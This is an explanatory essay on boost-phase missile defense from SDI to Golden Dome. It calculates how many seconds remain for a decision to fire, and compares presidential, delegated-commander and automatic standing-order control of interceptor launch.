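# Who Decides to Fire a Boost-Phase Missile Defense: Automatic Activation and Delegated Authority

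## What a boost-phase defense is and why its firing raised a question of authority

A boost-phase missile defense is a weapon system that destroys long-range ballistic missiles in the first minutes after launch, while their main rocket stages still burn. The United States has studied such defenses since about 1960 but has never deployed one. Its largest effort was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program that President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983. Golden Dome, which President Donald Trump announced in 2025, has revived the idea. Because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, a person or an automatic system has to give the order to fire almost as soon as the missile leaves the ground.

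### The four phases of flight

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) coasts for most of its flight. The boost phase is the first few minutes, when its engines burn. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, a paper for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the physicist Ashton Carter (1984) traced the flight of a hypothetical Soviet missile with the engines of the American MX. The first stage burns for 55 seconds and lifts the missile to 22 kilometers. The second burns for another 55 seconds, up to 82 kilometers, and the third for 60 seconds, up to about 200 kilometers, where the lowest satellites fly. This boost phase lasts about three minutes, compared with about five for the Soviet SS-18, a heavy liquid-fueled missile.

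In the post-boost phase that follows, only a small guided stage, called the bus, and its ten warheads remain of the missile. For about 500 seconds, the bus makes small changes to its path and releases a warhead after each one. It also scatters decoys, light objects that imitate warheads. The warheads and decoys then coast through space together in the midcourse phase, which lasts about 20 minutes according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988). In the terminal phase, the last 30 to 60 seconds, they fall back into the atmosphere, which slows the lighter decoys and burns them up.

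A defender can attack in any of these phases, and the planners of the 1980s meant to attack in several. The Department of Defense explained in *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984) that three layers, each missing one target in ten, would together let through one in a thousand and would probably cost less than a single, equally effective layer. But the later layers can handle a large attack only if the boost-phase layer has already reduced its size.

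### Why a defender wants to fire early, and from orbit

A missile is easiest to target while its booster is burning. The exhaust gives off hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation, which satellites can detect from very far away, and the United States already used such satellites for early warning. A decoy booster would have to give off as much infrared radiation. The missile is also slow at first, and its booster is generally easier to destroy than the warheads it carries.

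The main advantage of attacking during boost is that the missile's warheads and decoys are still together. The panel of scientists behind the Department of Defense study expected that a future booster could release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so one hit might leave the later layers of the defense with at least a hundred fewer targets. The hit can come at any moment up to burnout because, as Carter explained, the last few seconds of thrust supply much of the speed that the warheads need to reach the United States, and without it they fall far short. After burnout, hitting the bus accomplishes less with every warhead already released. Even the warheads still on board a wrecked bus keep coasting toward the United States, though perhaps nowhere near their targets.

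Soviet missile fields were spread over much of a very large country, and the defender had only minutes to reach the missiles above it. The weapons, or at least the mirrors that aimed them, therefore had to be overhead already. Carter considered a rocket interceptor that flies at 5 kilometers per second. An SS-18 boosts for 300 seconds, so the interceptor could cover at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 kilometers in that time, even if it left at the instant of launch. Satellites in low orbit circle the Earth, so others must replace each one as it moves out of range of a missile field. Carter estimated that a defender would need about 240 satellites to keep ten or so within range.

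He called the ratio between the two numbers, here 24, the absentee ratio. It greatly reduces the advantage of killing many warheads with one shot, because the defender must buy 24 satellites to be able to use one. The same calculation shows why the timing of the order to fire matters so much. In this idealized case, each second an interceptor waits shortens its reach by 5 kilometers.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

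Reagan announced the program in a televised speech on March 23, 1983, asking American scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." The speech surprised even specialists. Lakoff and York (1989) wrote in *A Shield in Space?*, a critical history of the program, that Reagan had not consulted his cabinet or the Defense and State departments. He also reopened the question of missile defense, which the two superpowers had settled in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by limiting each side to a hundred ground-based launchers.

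A panel of more than 50 scientists and engineers under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, then judged the technology promising. In 1984 the Defense Department set up the SDI Organization (SDIO) to run the research. Newspapers called the program "Star Wars." Reagan spoke of protecting people rather than missile silos, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) found that the program did not appear to aim to protect the population against a determined Soviet effort to get through the defense.

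SDIO's 1987 plan for a first deployment relied on space-based interceptors, small rockets that destroy a missile by colliding with it. Hundreds of satellites would orbit a few hundred kilometers up, each carrying about ten interceptors. Other satellites in much higher orbits would detect launches, and ground-based rockets would target warheads that got past the space-based interceptors.

Lasers and particle beams were to come later. A laser's light crosses thousands of kilometers in about a hundredth of a second, but it must then heat the missile's skin until the skin fails. In one of Carter's examples, a 20-megawatt laser with a 10-meter mirror must hold its beam on a moderately hardened booster 4,000 kilometers away for 6.6 seconds. Nobody had built anything close to such a weapon, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment thought that deployment of beam weapons probably could not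 begin before 2005 to 2010. So the debate over who would give the order to fire was mostly about interceptors, which need minutes to reach a missile rather than the seconds a laser needs to destroy one.

The Clinton administration ended the program in 1993 with no weapon in orbit. Golden Dome could require thousands of orbiting interceptors (Scoles, 2026, *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*). That constellation does not exist yet either.

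### From detection to hit

Detection begins with infrared telescopes on satellites in high orbits, which sweep the missile fields and record every source as hot as a booster. A single bright spot is weak evidence of a launch, so in a simplified procedure that the Office of Technology Assessment used as an illustration, the computer reports a launch only when a source appears in the same region on three sweeps in a row. Satellites in lower orbits then start to track the missile.

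The next step is to judge what the launches mean. Computers can count them, locate them and identify the type of missile. Somebody has to decide whether they are an attack, rather than a test or a satellite launch, either by interpreting this information at the time or by writing a rule beforehand.

The next step, activation, gives the defense permission to begin firing. Choosing each target is a separate decision. In the Office of Technology Assessment's outline of the chain, the permission comes "from higher authority if available, or as pre-authorized if not." In the outline's hypothetical example of advance permission, if three or more missiles rise within one minute, the computers release the interceptors when they detect the fourth. Under such a rule, people act only before the first launch, when they write the rule and switch it on.

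The remaining steps belong to battle management, the computing that turns sensor data into tracks and assigns weapons to targets. The computers calculate which satellites have which boosters in range, pair each interceptor with a target and send it a flight plan. The satellite ejects the interceptor, whose motor then ignites. Because the booster keeps accelerating, the interceptor has to aim at a point well ahead of it. The computers keep tracking the booster and sending corrections until the interceptor's own sensor can home in. They then assess whether the shot worked, and either remove the booster from the target list or keep it there for another attempt.

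The Office of Technology Assessment found that the designs of the time considered four points at which a person could intervene. A person could raise the system from its peacetime state to alert, and could release the weapons. During the battle, someone might switch the computers to a back-up program if the system was plainly misbehaving, or choose tactics for the terminal phase after seeing how the earlier phases had gone. Only the alert and the release come before the first shot. Commanders could take minutes or hours to decide on the alert, but they would have to release the weapons within a few minutes of launch at most. After that, nobody could approve interceptors one at a time, because hundreds or thousands might have to be fired within minutes.

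Fletcher's panel had left the decision to release weapons entirely to authorities outside the system. According to the Department of Defense summary, the system would pass its data to these authorities, who would then take "appropriate actions with respect to weapons release." The summary does not identify them.

### Three questions inside one

In this debate, "human control" can refer to whether a human decides at all, which human decides, or what the decision covers. People on both sides often used the phrase without saying which they meant.

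The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit* reported in January 1988 that defense officials had pledged that a human, not a computer, would choose whether to turn on the defense. That pledge settles whether a human decides, but not which human or what that person would be approving. The choice could fall to the President, a general or a duty officer on the night shift, and the officials added that in a crisis the President might delegate the authority to the system's military commander. One press of a switch might approve a volley at four missiles on a screen or hand the rest of the battle to the computers. The newspaper found that the officials could not yet say how much power people would have once the fighting began.

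Presidential authority and human control do not always go together. A president could sign an order in peacetime that lets the computers fire on the fourth launch. The highest authority in the country would have made the decision, but nobody would make one on the day of the launches. Alternatively, an officer could watch the screens around the clock with authority to release the weapons at will. A human would then decide on the day, but the President may learn of it afterward. A critic who fears computers will prefer the officer, while one who fears that the President will be cut out has little reason to prefer either arrangement.

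The same ambiguity has come back with Golden Dome. Its manager, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can shift toward automation as the threat speeds up (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026, *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*). The remark is about how much people would do, not which people would do it or with whose permission.

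All three questions come from the worry that the boosters may burn out before the President can make a decision. He may be asleep, on an airplane or giving a speech when the first missile rises, and an aide has to reach him, tell him what the satellites have detected and get an answer. A president deciding whether to retaliate has most of the missile's half-hour flight to do it. For a boost-phase defense, Carter thought people would have a minute at most, and he wrote of a "likely need for the defense to activate itself autonomously." Four years later the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that any human operators would probably need the authority to release weapons themselves, since there might be no time to consult anyone above them. Senators had raised the problem with administration officials at a hearing in 1984, and in 1987 Congress required a human decision in Section 224 of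 that year's defense authorization act.

Pentagon officials replied, The Christian Science Monitor also reported, that an attack would almost certainly follow days or weeks of rising tension, so no commander was likely to face a complete surprise with only seconds to react. This argument has some merit, because rising tension would give the White House time to keep the President near a telephone and brief him on the choices. But it would not show that missiles had left their silos, and satellites can detect a launch only once the boosters are burning.

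## How many seconds are left for a decision

The time left for a decision is whatever remains of the boost phase after detection, communication and the interceptor's flight have used up their share:

decision time = burn time − detection time − communication time − interceptor flight time

Detection time runs from ignition until the satellites report a launch. Communication time is the time it takes to get that report to whoever decides and to get the order to the weapons. A radio signal takes only about an eighth of a second to reach the high orbits where warning satellites fly, so nearly all of the communication time is spent finding people and telling them what is happening. Published time lines tend not to list communication time separately, so it must be subtracted from the decision time.

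### The time budget for three kinds of missile

Burn time is the largest part of the time budget, and the attacker chooses it. The liquid-fuel SS-18 burns for about 300 seconds, to an altitude of 300 to 400 kilometers, and the solid-fuel MX burns for about 180 seconds. Carter also considered fast-burn boosters, missiles designed to escape boost-phase defenses, which would burn out in 50 to 60 seconds, at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometers.

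For the other items, The Christian Science Monitor reported Pentagon figures in January 1988. American sensors would register an attack about 30 seconds after it began, and space-based interceptors would need two minutes or more to reach their targets. With a flight of exactly two minutes, the budget looks like this:

| Missile | Burn time | Detection | Interceptor flight | Left for communication and decision |
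|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel (SS-18) | 300 s | 30 s | 120 s | 150 s |
| Solid-fuel (MX type) | 180 s | 30 s | 120 s | 30 s |
| Fast-burn | 50 s | 30 s | 120 s | −100 s |

The negative number means the defense has already failed. An interceptor that needs two minutes to reach a fast-burn booster would have to launch 70 seconds before the missile does.

The first row fit most of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs of 1984, which were slow-burning liquid-fuel types, but the second row was the safer one to plan for because a defense would not be ready for years. The Office of Technology Assessment later judged that the first SDI system might be technically deployable between 1995 and 2000, and only on optimistic assumptions. The next generation of Soviet missiles was reportedly going to use solid fuel, and Carter thought it reasonable to assume that in 15 to 20 years the Soviet Union would have as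 many missiles as before, with burn times like the MX's.

### The 28 seconds in the SDI time line

In the SDI timeline that the newspaper described, the interceptors left about 58 seconds after the Soviet missiles began to rise. Detection came at about 30 seconds, so the commander had 28 seconds to decide whether to switch the defense on.

The 28 seconds left for a decision was a design choice, not a physical limit. If a missile burns for 300 seconds and an interceptor needs two minutes to reach it, the interceptor can leave as late as 180 seconds after the missile's launch. The commander would then have 150 seconds to decide. The planners gave up 122 of those seconds so that the interceptors could fly longer and reach boosters farther away. An interceptor that leaves at 58 seconds has 242 seconds to fly, about twice as long as one that leaves at 180, and can cover about four times the area.

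A solid-fuel missile leaves almost no choice about when to fire. For a two-minute flight, the latest moment to fire is 180 − 120 = 60 seconds after launch, nearly the same as the 58 seconds on the time line. The newspaper did not report how the planners arrived at their figure, but a schedule for missiles of the MX type would have looked much like theirs.

### What waiting costs

Suppose that an interceptor flies at 6 kilometers per second, a little faster than the one in Carter's example, and reaches that speed at once:

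reach = 6 km/s × (burn time − time of interceptor launch)

If a missile burns for 300 seconds, an interceptor launched at 58 seconds and flying at 6 kilometers per second can reach 6 × 242 = 1,452 kilometers before burnout. Launched at 100 seconds, it can reach 6 × 200 = 1,200 kilometers, or 17% less. Because the interceptor can fly in any direction, the area it covers is proportional to the square of its reach. That area shrinks by about a third, since (1,200 ÷ 1,452)² = 0.68.

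Against a 180-second burn, the same 42-second delay cuts the reach from 732 to 480 kilometers and the area by about 57%.

If each interceptor covers a third less ground, about a third fewer can reach any given missile field. To compensate for launching at 100 seconds instead of 58, the defender would need nearly 1.5 times as many satellites against the slow missiles and 2.3 times as many against the solid-fuel ones. These figures slightly understate the number needed. A real interceptor spends the first part of its flight gaining speed, so a delay takes away a larger share of its useful flying time.

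Lieutenant General James Abrahamson, the director of SDIO, was more optimistic. In the letter where he promised Senator Dale Bumpers that a human would make the final decision, he also judged that "boost phase performance degradation" would be minimal if the decision came 40 to 100 seconds after launch. With detection 30 seconds after launch, the commander would have 10 to 70 seconds to decide.

The simple calculation does not support his view that the loss is minimal. An interceptor launched at 100 seconds instead of 40 loses 41% of its area against an SS-18 and 67% against an MX-type missile.

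Abrahamson's estimate is plausible for a small attack with the missiles the Soviet Union had in 1988, but it is probably wrong for a large attack with solid-fuel missiles. If only a few missiles rise, the defense needs only a few interceptors in range, and a constellation built to meet a large attack would have plenty to spare, so the commander could wait until 100 seconds and might lose nothing. But SDI's purpose was to meet an attack by hundreds of missiles or more, when every interceptor in range would count. An interceptor that arrives too late for the booster may still catch the bus, and Carter calculated that one with 500 seconds to reach the bus could come from 2,500 kilometers away. But Abrahamson's claim was about performance in the boost phase, so those later intercepts don't support it.

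### Buying time with speed

A designer can also give the commander more time by building a faster interceptor. An interceptor launched at 100 seconds would have to fly at about 7.3 kilometers per second to cover the 1,452 kilometers that the slower one covers when launched at 58 seconds.

That extra speed requires more propellant, and then still more to accelerate the added propellant. Carter's idealized interceptor weighed 80 kilograms if it had to reach 5 kilometers per second and 420 kilograms if it had to reach 10. Interpolating between these weights gives an increase of about 50 percent for an interceptor that flies at 7.3 kilometers per second instead of 6, so every interceptor in orbit would have to be that much heavier to give the commander the extra 42 seconds.

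A laser needs no time for an interceptor to fly to its target, but in a large attack it must destroy the boosters one after another. In Carter's example, the lasers hold their fire for about 30 seconds while the defense confirms the warning and the missiles climb high enough for the beam to reach them. That leaves each laser 150 of the 180 seconds, enough to destroy about 90 boosters at 1.7 seconds each. Against 1,400 boosters launched together, the United States would need 15 lasers in position, or about 160 in orbit once the absentee ratio is included.

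If the commander takes another 28 seconds to decide, each laser has 122 seconds left instead of 150, and the constellation has to grow by about 23%, to nearly 200 satellites. The same delay would require about 50% more interceptor satellites, because their number is inversely proportional to the square of the time left. Lasers give the commander only somewhat more time than interceptors in a massive attack, but much more in a small one. One laser could destroy four missiles in about seven seconds, not counting the time it needs to swing between targets, so the commander could think for more than two minutes.

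A neutral particle beam, a stream of fast hydrogen atoms, breaks up in even very thin air. It could have attacked an MX-type missile only above 160 kilometers, in roughly the last ten seconds of the burn. A commander could therefore have deliberated for more than two minutes without delaying the shot.

One proposal for the X-ray laser, a weapon powered by a nuclear explosion, left almost no time for a decision. The lasers would be kept on submarines near the Soviet coast and launched into space on warning of an attack. Carter found that with instant warning, such a weapon might get into position a few seconds before a missile like the MX burned out. He listed developments that would make the scheme useless, including faster Soviet missiles, slow communication with the submarine and a requirement for a human decision.

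No commander today has a laser that can disable an ICBM during boost. Experts widely agree that such lasers will not be feasible within 15 years, according to *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society report by physicists and engineers on defending the United States against North Korean missiles.

### How fast-burn boosters close the window

Studies for the Defense Department in the early 1980s found that a missile about the size of the MX could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25% less payload. A version of Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that the United States was then studying, would have burned out in 50 seconds.

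Carter called fast-burn boosters "a potent, even decisive, countermeasure" against almost every boost-phase concept. An interceptor could not reach one in time, even if nobody took any time to decide. Carter imagined a satellite orbiting at 400 kilometers, directly above a booster that burns out at 100. The interceptor would have to descend 300 kilometers, but at 5 kilometers per second it would cover only 250 in 50 seconds, even without waiting for detection. Lasers would do better, but they would have only 20 to 40 seconds to destroy the whole attack, and Carter estimated that the United States would need 800 to 1,600 of them instead of 160. A 28-second decision would take up most or all of that time.

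According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting*, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger argued at a White House meeting in February 1987 that the Soviets could counter space-based interceptors only with great effort, and that the defense would meanwhile make their military planning much less certain.

Switching to missiles that burn out at 80 or 90 kilometers would have taken considerable effort. At that height the air is still too thick to release warheads accurately or use light decoys, so the missile needs another 10 to 15 seconds of careful maneuvering, during which a defense could attack the bus, the stage that carries the warheads. The small American missiles would have cost $10 million to $15 million each, two to three times as much per warhead as the MX. Replacing 1,400 missiles would also have taken years. Some analysts even welcomed the prospect, because it might push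 the Soviet Union from large missiles with many warheads to small single-warhead ones, which they considered less dangerous in a crisis.

That would benefit arms control, but the commander would still have no time to decide. The Soviet Union would not have needed to shorten the burn to 50 seconds, since in the simple budget a two-minute burn already leaves −30 seconds for a decision. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that, as faster-burning Soviet missiles came into service, the United States would probably have to develop beam weapons to keep intercepting them during boost.

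The 2025 report puts the boost phase of current ICBMs at three to five minutes. But a defense that worked only against slow-burning missiles would give an adversary a reason to build faster-burning ones.

### High Frontier and firing before the launch

In 1982 High Frontier, a private group led by General Daniel Graham, published a plan for a shield of orbiting interceptors much like SDIO's later first phase. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the plan called for firing the interceptors before the Soviet missiles had left the ground, which makes the decision time negative when counted from launch.

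The reason was that the interceptors would leave their satellites at only 1 kilometer per second. The plan had 432 satellites at an altitude of 600 kilometers. An SS-18 burns for 300 seconds, and in that time such an interceptor covers 300 kilometers. It must descend 200 kilometers to the height where the booster burns out, so it can travel only about 220 kilometers sideways. Carter estimated that a defense with so short a reach would need thousands of satellites to cover the Soviet missile fields at all times.

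In the one worked example in the group's description, the interceptor launches 53 seconds before its target and hits it just before burnout. The flight takes about 350 seconds, so the time left for a decision is 300 − 30 − 350 = −80 seconds. The head start extends the interceptor's sideways reach to about 290 kilometers and increases the area it covers by about 70%, which may be why the group used it. Carter pointed out that the group never explained how the United States would know in advance when the Soviets would launch. A single example is also weaker evidence than a stated policy of firing first, so the newspaper's wording may be a little strong.

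A commander following the example would have had hours or days to decide, but he would have had to act before any launch, on a forecast that missiles were about to rise from a particular field at a particular minute. Even the early shot would have failed against a missile of the MX type. An interceptor at that speed needs 400 seconds to drop from 600 kilometers to the height where the MX burns out, and the MX reaches that height in 180 seconds.

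### Decision times in later studies

The most detailed public calculation came after SDI had ended. Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004), in *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, examined defenses against single missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran. Unlike the SDI planners, they counted decision time only from the moment the defense has a firing solution, a track of the missile good enough to aim an interceptor. They expected a defense with modern satellites to need at least 45 to 65 seconds after launch to get one. Everything after that counts as decision time, including communication, checks on the defense itself and attempts to identify the missile.

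An interceptor has to hit the missile before it is fast enough to reach the United States, which can be as much as 40 seconds before burnout. The simple formula uses the full burn time, so it overstates how much time the defense has.

The decision times they found depended on where the interceptors could be based:

- Against a liquid-fuel missile from North Korea, interceptors at 6.5 kilometers per second, based in Russia or the Sea of Japan, would have to leave within about 40 seconds of the firing solution.
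- Against a solid-fuel missile from North Korea, the allowance is 30 to 40 seconds, but only with interceptors that reach about 10 kilometers per second, faster than an ICBM.
- Against a liquid-fuel missile from Iran, interceptors at 10 kilometers per second in the Persian Gulf would leave about 15 seconds. Slower ones, at 6.5 kilometers per second, would leave about 30 if the United States could base them in Turkmenistan or on the Caspian Sea.
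- Against a solid-fuel missile from Iran, even the fastest interceptors in the best places would leave less than 10 seconds, which the group thought unlikely to be enough for a working system.

They concluded that in most situations the decision to fire "would have to be almost automatic." The boost phase is also too short for the defense to see a miss and shoot again.

The 2025 report uses the same definition. It puts detection of a liquid-fuel missile at about 45 seconds and the firing solution at about 65. For a solid-fuel missile, the times are 30 and 45 seconds.

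SDI's 28 seconds were less useful to the commander than they appeared, because they began at detection and the computers had to work out the missiles' tracks while he was deciding. By the 2025 figures, launching interceptors at 58 seconds would mean firing 13 seconds after the computers had a firing solution for a solid-fuel missile, but 7 seconds before they had one for a liquid-fuel missile. A commander can start thinking while the computers are still tracking, but for much of that time he would know that something hot was rising and little about where it was going.

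### The price of 30 seconds

Unusually, the same report calculates how decision time affects the number of orbiting interceptors the United States would need against North Korean missiles. It compares launching the interceptors as soon as there is a firing solution with giving someone 30 seconds to decide. It models a liquid-fuel missile on the Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and a solid-fuel missile on the Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds.

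| Attack | No decision time | 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One liquid-fuel missile | 400 | 500 |
| Four liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten liquid-fuel missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| One solid-fuel missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten solid-fuel missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

The square rule from the worked example explains most of the difference. The interceptors in this model accelerate at 10 g to 4 kilometers per second, which takes about 40 seconds and shortens their reach by the equivalent of 20 seconds at full speed. Against the liquid-fuel missile, they leave at 65 seconds and must hit by 285, so they have the equivalent of 200 seconds at full speed, or 170 if someone takes 30 seconds to decide. The number of interceptors should therefore rise by a factor of (200 ÷ 170)² = 1.38, and it does in the four- and ten-missile cases. Against the solid-fuel missile, the equivalent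 times are 100 and 70 seconds, which give a factor of 2.04, somewhat below the 2.25 in the table.

The report estimates that 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion. According to the table, adding 30 seconds of decision time against ten liquid-fuel missiles takes 1,500 more interceptors. At the report's rate, these would cost about $27 billion to $49 billion, or $0.9 billion to $1.6 billion per second. Against ten solid-fuel missiles, the 20,000 extra interceptors would cost about $360 billion to $650 billion.

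These prices could fall a long way, because they rest on cost estimates from 2012 and commercial companies have since made it much cheaper to launch satellites. The American Physical Society report says interceptor costs might drop by a factor of ten or more, but it expresses doubt that cheap commercial hardware would be reliable enough for this job. It also leaves open whether better sensors and machine learning could shorten the time needed to estimate a missile's path and decide whether to fire. Nobody has yet quantified that improvement.

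Other assumptions favor the defense: the interceptors never fail, the attacker uses no countermeasures, and the system is not meant to protect Alaska or the northern parts of the East Coast, the West Coast and the Midwest. To protect the northern cities, the interceptors would have to hit 10 seconds earlier, and for Alaska about 20 to 25 seconds earlier, which would leave less time for the decision.

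### Golden Dome

President Trump's order of January 2025 asked for a design that includes large numbers of space-based interceptors capable of boost-phase intercept. Lamb (2026), the physicist who chaired the 2025 study, said in the seminar talk *The Golden Dome Proposal* that the boost phase lasts about three minutes, within a range of two to five. With the 1988 figures for detection and flight, a five-minute boost phase would leave 150 seconds for a decision, a three-minute one would leave 30 seconds, and a two-minute one would leave no time.

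The system, as publicly described, leaves little time for deliberation. Scoles wrote in *Scientific American* that an interceptor receives its order to fire "almost instantly" after the satellites send their alert. She also reported two estimates of the constellation's size. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculated that about 1,900 interceptors would keep an average of two within range of every point on Earth, enough to counter one missile. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that countering ten missiles launched nearly at once would take about 7,800 satellites.

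These estimates are hard to compare without knowing how much time each allows for the decision. Harrison's number falls between the American Physical Society's lowest and highest figures for a single missile (400 and 3,600). The budget office's falls between the society's figures for ten missiles (4,000 and 36,000). In both cases, the highest figure is nine times the lowest, entirely because of the type of missile and the 30 seconds of decision time.

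An adversary can also shorten the time left for a decision by building missiles that burn faster. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) argues that Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures, and that the interceptors would be an expensive and brittle defense. If that is right, a constellation that gives its commander 30 seconds to decide when it is completed may give him less time a few years later.

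The United States would have to choose the decision time before it builds the constellation, because the number of interceptors needed depends on that time. If it buys only enough for automatic firing, a later president can still insist on 30 seconds to decide, but the interceptors would then launch 30 seconds late and be unable to reach some of the missiles.

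## Choosing who holds the authority: president, commander or standing order

Once planners know how many seconds a boost-phase defense leaves for a decision to fire, they have to choose who makes it. The President can decide after the launch. He can delegate the decision in advance to a military commander, either permanently or only while forces are on a raised alert. He can also sign a standing order that lets the computers fire under conditions he has approved. Delegating to a commander saves time and a standing order saves more, but in both cases the President makes his part of the decision on some earlier day rather than during the attack.

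### The President decides after the launch

Giving the US president the authority to fire would be the simplest option, since the president already decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but it would also be the slowest. Cooper (1985) listed the steps involved in *Time Constraints on Release Authority*, a paper he wrote as a cadet at the US Air Force Academy. Officers have to assess the launch and notify their superiors, someone has to decide whether it warrants a response, the authority to fire has to come back down the chain of command, and the crew has to confirm the order.

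All of this would have to fit into the 150 seconds that the simple time budget leaves against an SS-18, or the 30 seconds it leaves against a missile like the MX. A president already on the line with his generals might manage it in 150 seconds, but he could only hear a sentence or two and answer yes or no in 30. He would know only what the officer had just told him, so his consent would add little to the officer's judgment.

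If nobody can reach the President, the defense stays off and the boosters burn out. That loss is serious but not total, because the warheads then coast for about 20 minutes, during which aides can probably find him or a successor. Christopher St. Cyr, another cadet who wrote on the subject that spring, reported that analysts working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff had found that the defense quickly lost effectiveness as the order was delayed during the boost phase. It lost much more once the missiles had released their warheads and decoys, but a few more minutes of delay after that made little difference. A president could therefore keep the decision about the later layers with little loss of effectiveness, while keeping the boost-phase decision would weaken the defense.

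The president might also be dead. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense System Architecture* (1988), Soviet doctrine called for eliminating the National Command Authorities, meaning the president and the secretary of defense or their successors. This danger applies mostly to later waves of an attack, because no warhead has landed when the first boosters are burning, unless the Soviet Union has opened with missiles from submarines off the American coast.

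### A commander decides under delegated authority

If the authority is delegated in advance, the officer who receives the warning does not have to telephone for permission and can use nearly all of the 28 seconds in SDI's time line to decide. St. Cyr proposed giving the authority to the commander of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, because he would be one of the first to receive the warning and could analyze it faster than anyone else. St. Cyr saw no need for the President to hold the authority, since the weapons were not nuclear and an accidental activation would not cause destruction in the Soviet Union.

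A commander cannot always be on watch, and in a surprise attack the authority is useful only to whoever is. Delegation to the commander therefore tends to become delegation to a colonel or brigadier general on his staff.

The President would still control the instructions. In *Deploying Missile Defense*, a National Defense University paper, Bunn (2004) wrote that the President "always calls the shots but is not necessarily the trigger puller." He approves the guidance in peacetime and can revise it as a crisis builds. If the enemy spreads its launches over hours or days, he can change the guidance between them, but if he changed it during an engagement, the defense would probably lose some of its shots.

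The commander may misjudge what he sees, and his incentives favor firing. Firing at nothing would waste some interceptors, but holding back during a real attack would let hundreds of warheads through. An officer who sees the choice this way will not ask for much evidence, and the people responsible for considering how Moscow would react to a mistaken shot will not be present.

### Authority that changes with the alert level

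A compromise is to give the commander authority only when tension is high. Pentagon officials described this possibility to The Christian Science Monitor in January 1988. They said politicians might have to give the go-ahead in peacetime, but SDI's researchers were not sure how. Dale Seastrom, a manager at the contractor Ford Aerospace, told the newspaper that to his knowledge "virtually no work" had gone into how to control the system. His company was spending its own money on a prototype battle-management center in Colorado, partly to find out whether a person could switch on the defense in time.

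Under this scheme, a commander decides during an alert and the President decides the rest of the time, so the speed of the decision depends on who holds the authority. Civilians choose when to give up control, and they can take it back when the crisis passes. Golden Dome's manager has described a similar sliding scale for automation.

The scheme fails if leaders raise the alert too late. In a surprise attack in peacetime, the duty officer would still have to find a politician, though Pentagon officials thought such an attack very unlikely. Even in an obvious crisis, leaders may hesitate because the adversary would notice the alert. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization listed measures such as activating or moving the orbiting interceptors and launching extra sensors, and suggested that the United States might take some of them openly to show its resolve. A president trying to calm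 the crisis would have a reason to put off these measures, and the delegation with them. He could avoid this problem by delegating the authority in a secret message and leaving the satellites as they are.

It also matters who may declare the alert. If the commander can raise it himself, he can give himself the authority to fire.

### A standing order with a veto

A standing order, such as the Office of Technology Assessment's fourth-launch rule, requires no time for a human decision after the launch. Civilian control then consists of writing the conditions for firing, switching the rule on and making sure it is later switched off.

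Cooper argued for automatic release that a person could still stop. He assumed that the defense could track missiles throughout their flight, that only a massive surprise attack required an immediate response, and that such an attack looks different from a space launch or a natural event. The boost-phase layer would release its weapons automatically when it detected many ICBMs rising, and the other layers would go on alert. A general serving as "watch officer," in an aircraft or on a space battle station, could withhold the release. If only a few missiles rose and he was unsure what they were, he would hold fire and let the later layers engage them once he confirmed the threat or the President gave permission.

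Cooper reasoned in terms of positive and negative control, two concepts from nuclear command. Positive control is the assurance that forces will act when they should, and negative control is the assurance that they will not act by accident or without permission. Increasing one generally reduces the other. Cooper thought a missile defense could favor positive control more than the nuclear forces do, because a stray laser beam weakens with distance and a stray interceptor burns up in the atmosphere. He added that in most models of missile defenses, effectiveness fell sharply if the release came 100 seconds late or more.

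Under Cooper's veto, a person has to act to stop the weapons from firing, so a dead communication link leaves the defense on. The same failure would leave it off if a person had to act before the weapons could fire. With a veto, an officer who is confused or has left his seat also approves the attack without meaning to.

Another problem is that Cooper set no waiting period for the veto. If the boost-phase weapons fire immediately, the watch officer can stop only those that have not yet launched. If they wait for his decision, the system is hardly faster than a commander with delegated authority, who needs about as long to decide and then only has to press a button.

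The conditions can also be met by accident. Cooper correctly pointed out that nobody launches satellites in large numbers at once, but armed forces do launch missiles in exercises. In the same collection of cadet papers, David Larson described a Soviet antisatellite test on June 18, 1982. Within six hours of launching the antisatellite weapon, the Soviet Union also fired two ICBMs, an intermediate-range missile, a submarine missile and two defensive missiles. A rule that counts launches within one minute would probably have ignored these launches, but a rule with a longer time limit might have activated the defense.

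### The commander in SDIO's plans

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told Congress in January 1988 that the first phase would be under "positive man-in-the-loop command and control" from centers in the United States. Officially, then, it chose neither a standing order nor a commander who could fire on his own.

A new commander in chief for strategic defense would run the system from a dedicated command center. Warning satellites would send data there to help officers judge the threat, with continuing updates on the number of missiles, their type and their launch points. An operations center, perhaps in the same place, would keep the system ready from day to day and direct several regional centers that maintained the ground equipment. If an attack destroyed the main command center, a regional one could take its place under procedures written beforehand. Those procedures would also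 have to transfer the authority to fire, or the regional officers could not use the defense.

SDIO placed the command center inside the National Military Command System, the network through which the President and the secretary of defense direct American forces. SDIO intended this to make the defense directly accountable to them and coordinate it with the nuclear forces. In SDIO's outline for the later phases, the commander could prepare the defense during a conflict under his rules of engagement and "seek employment authority."

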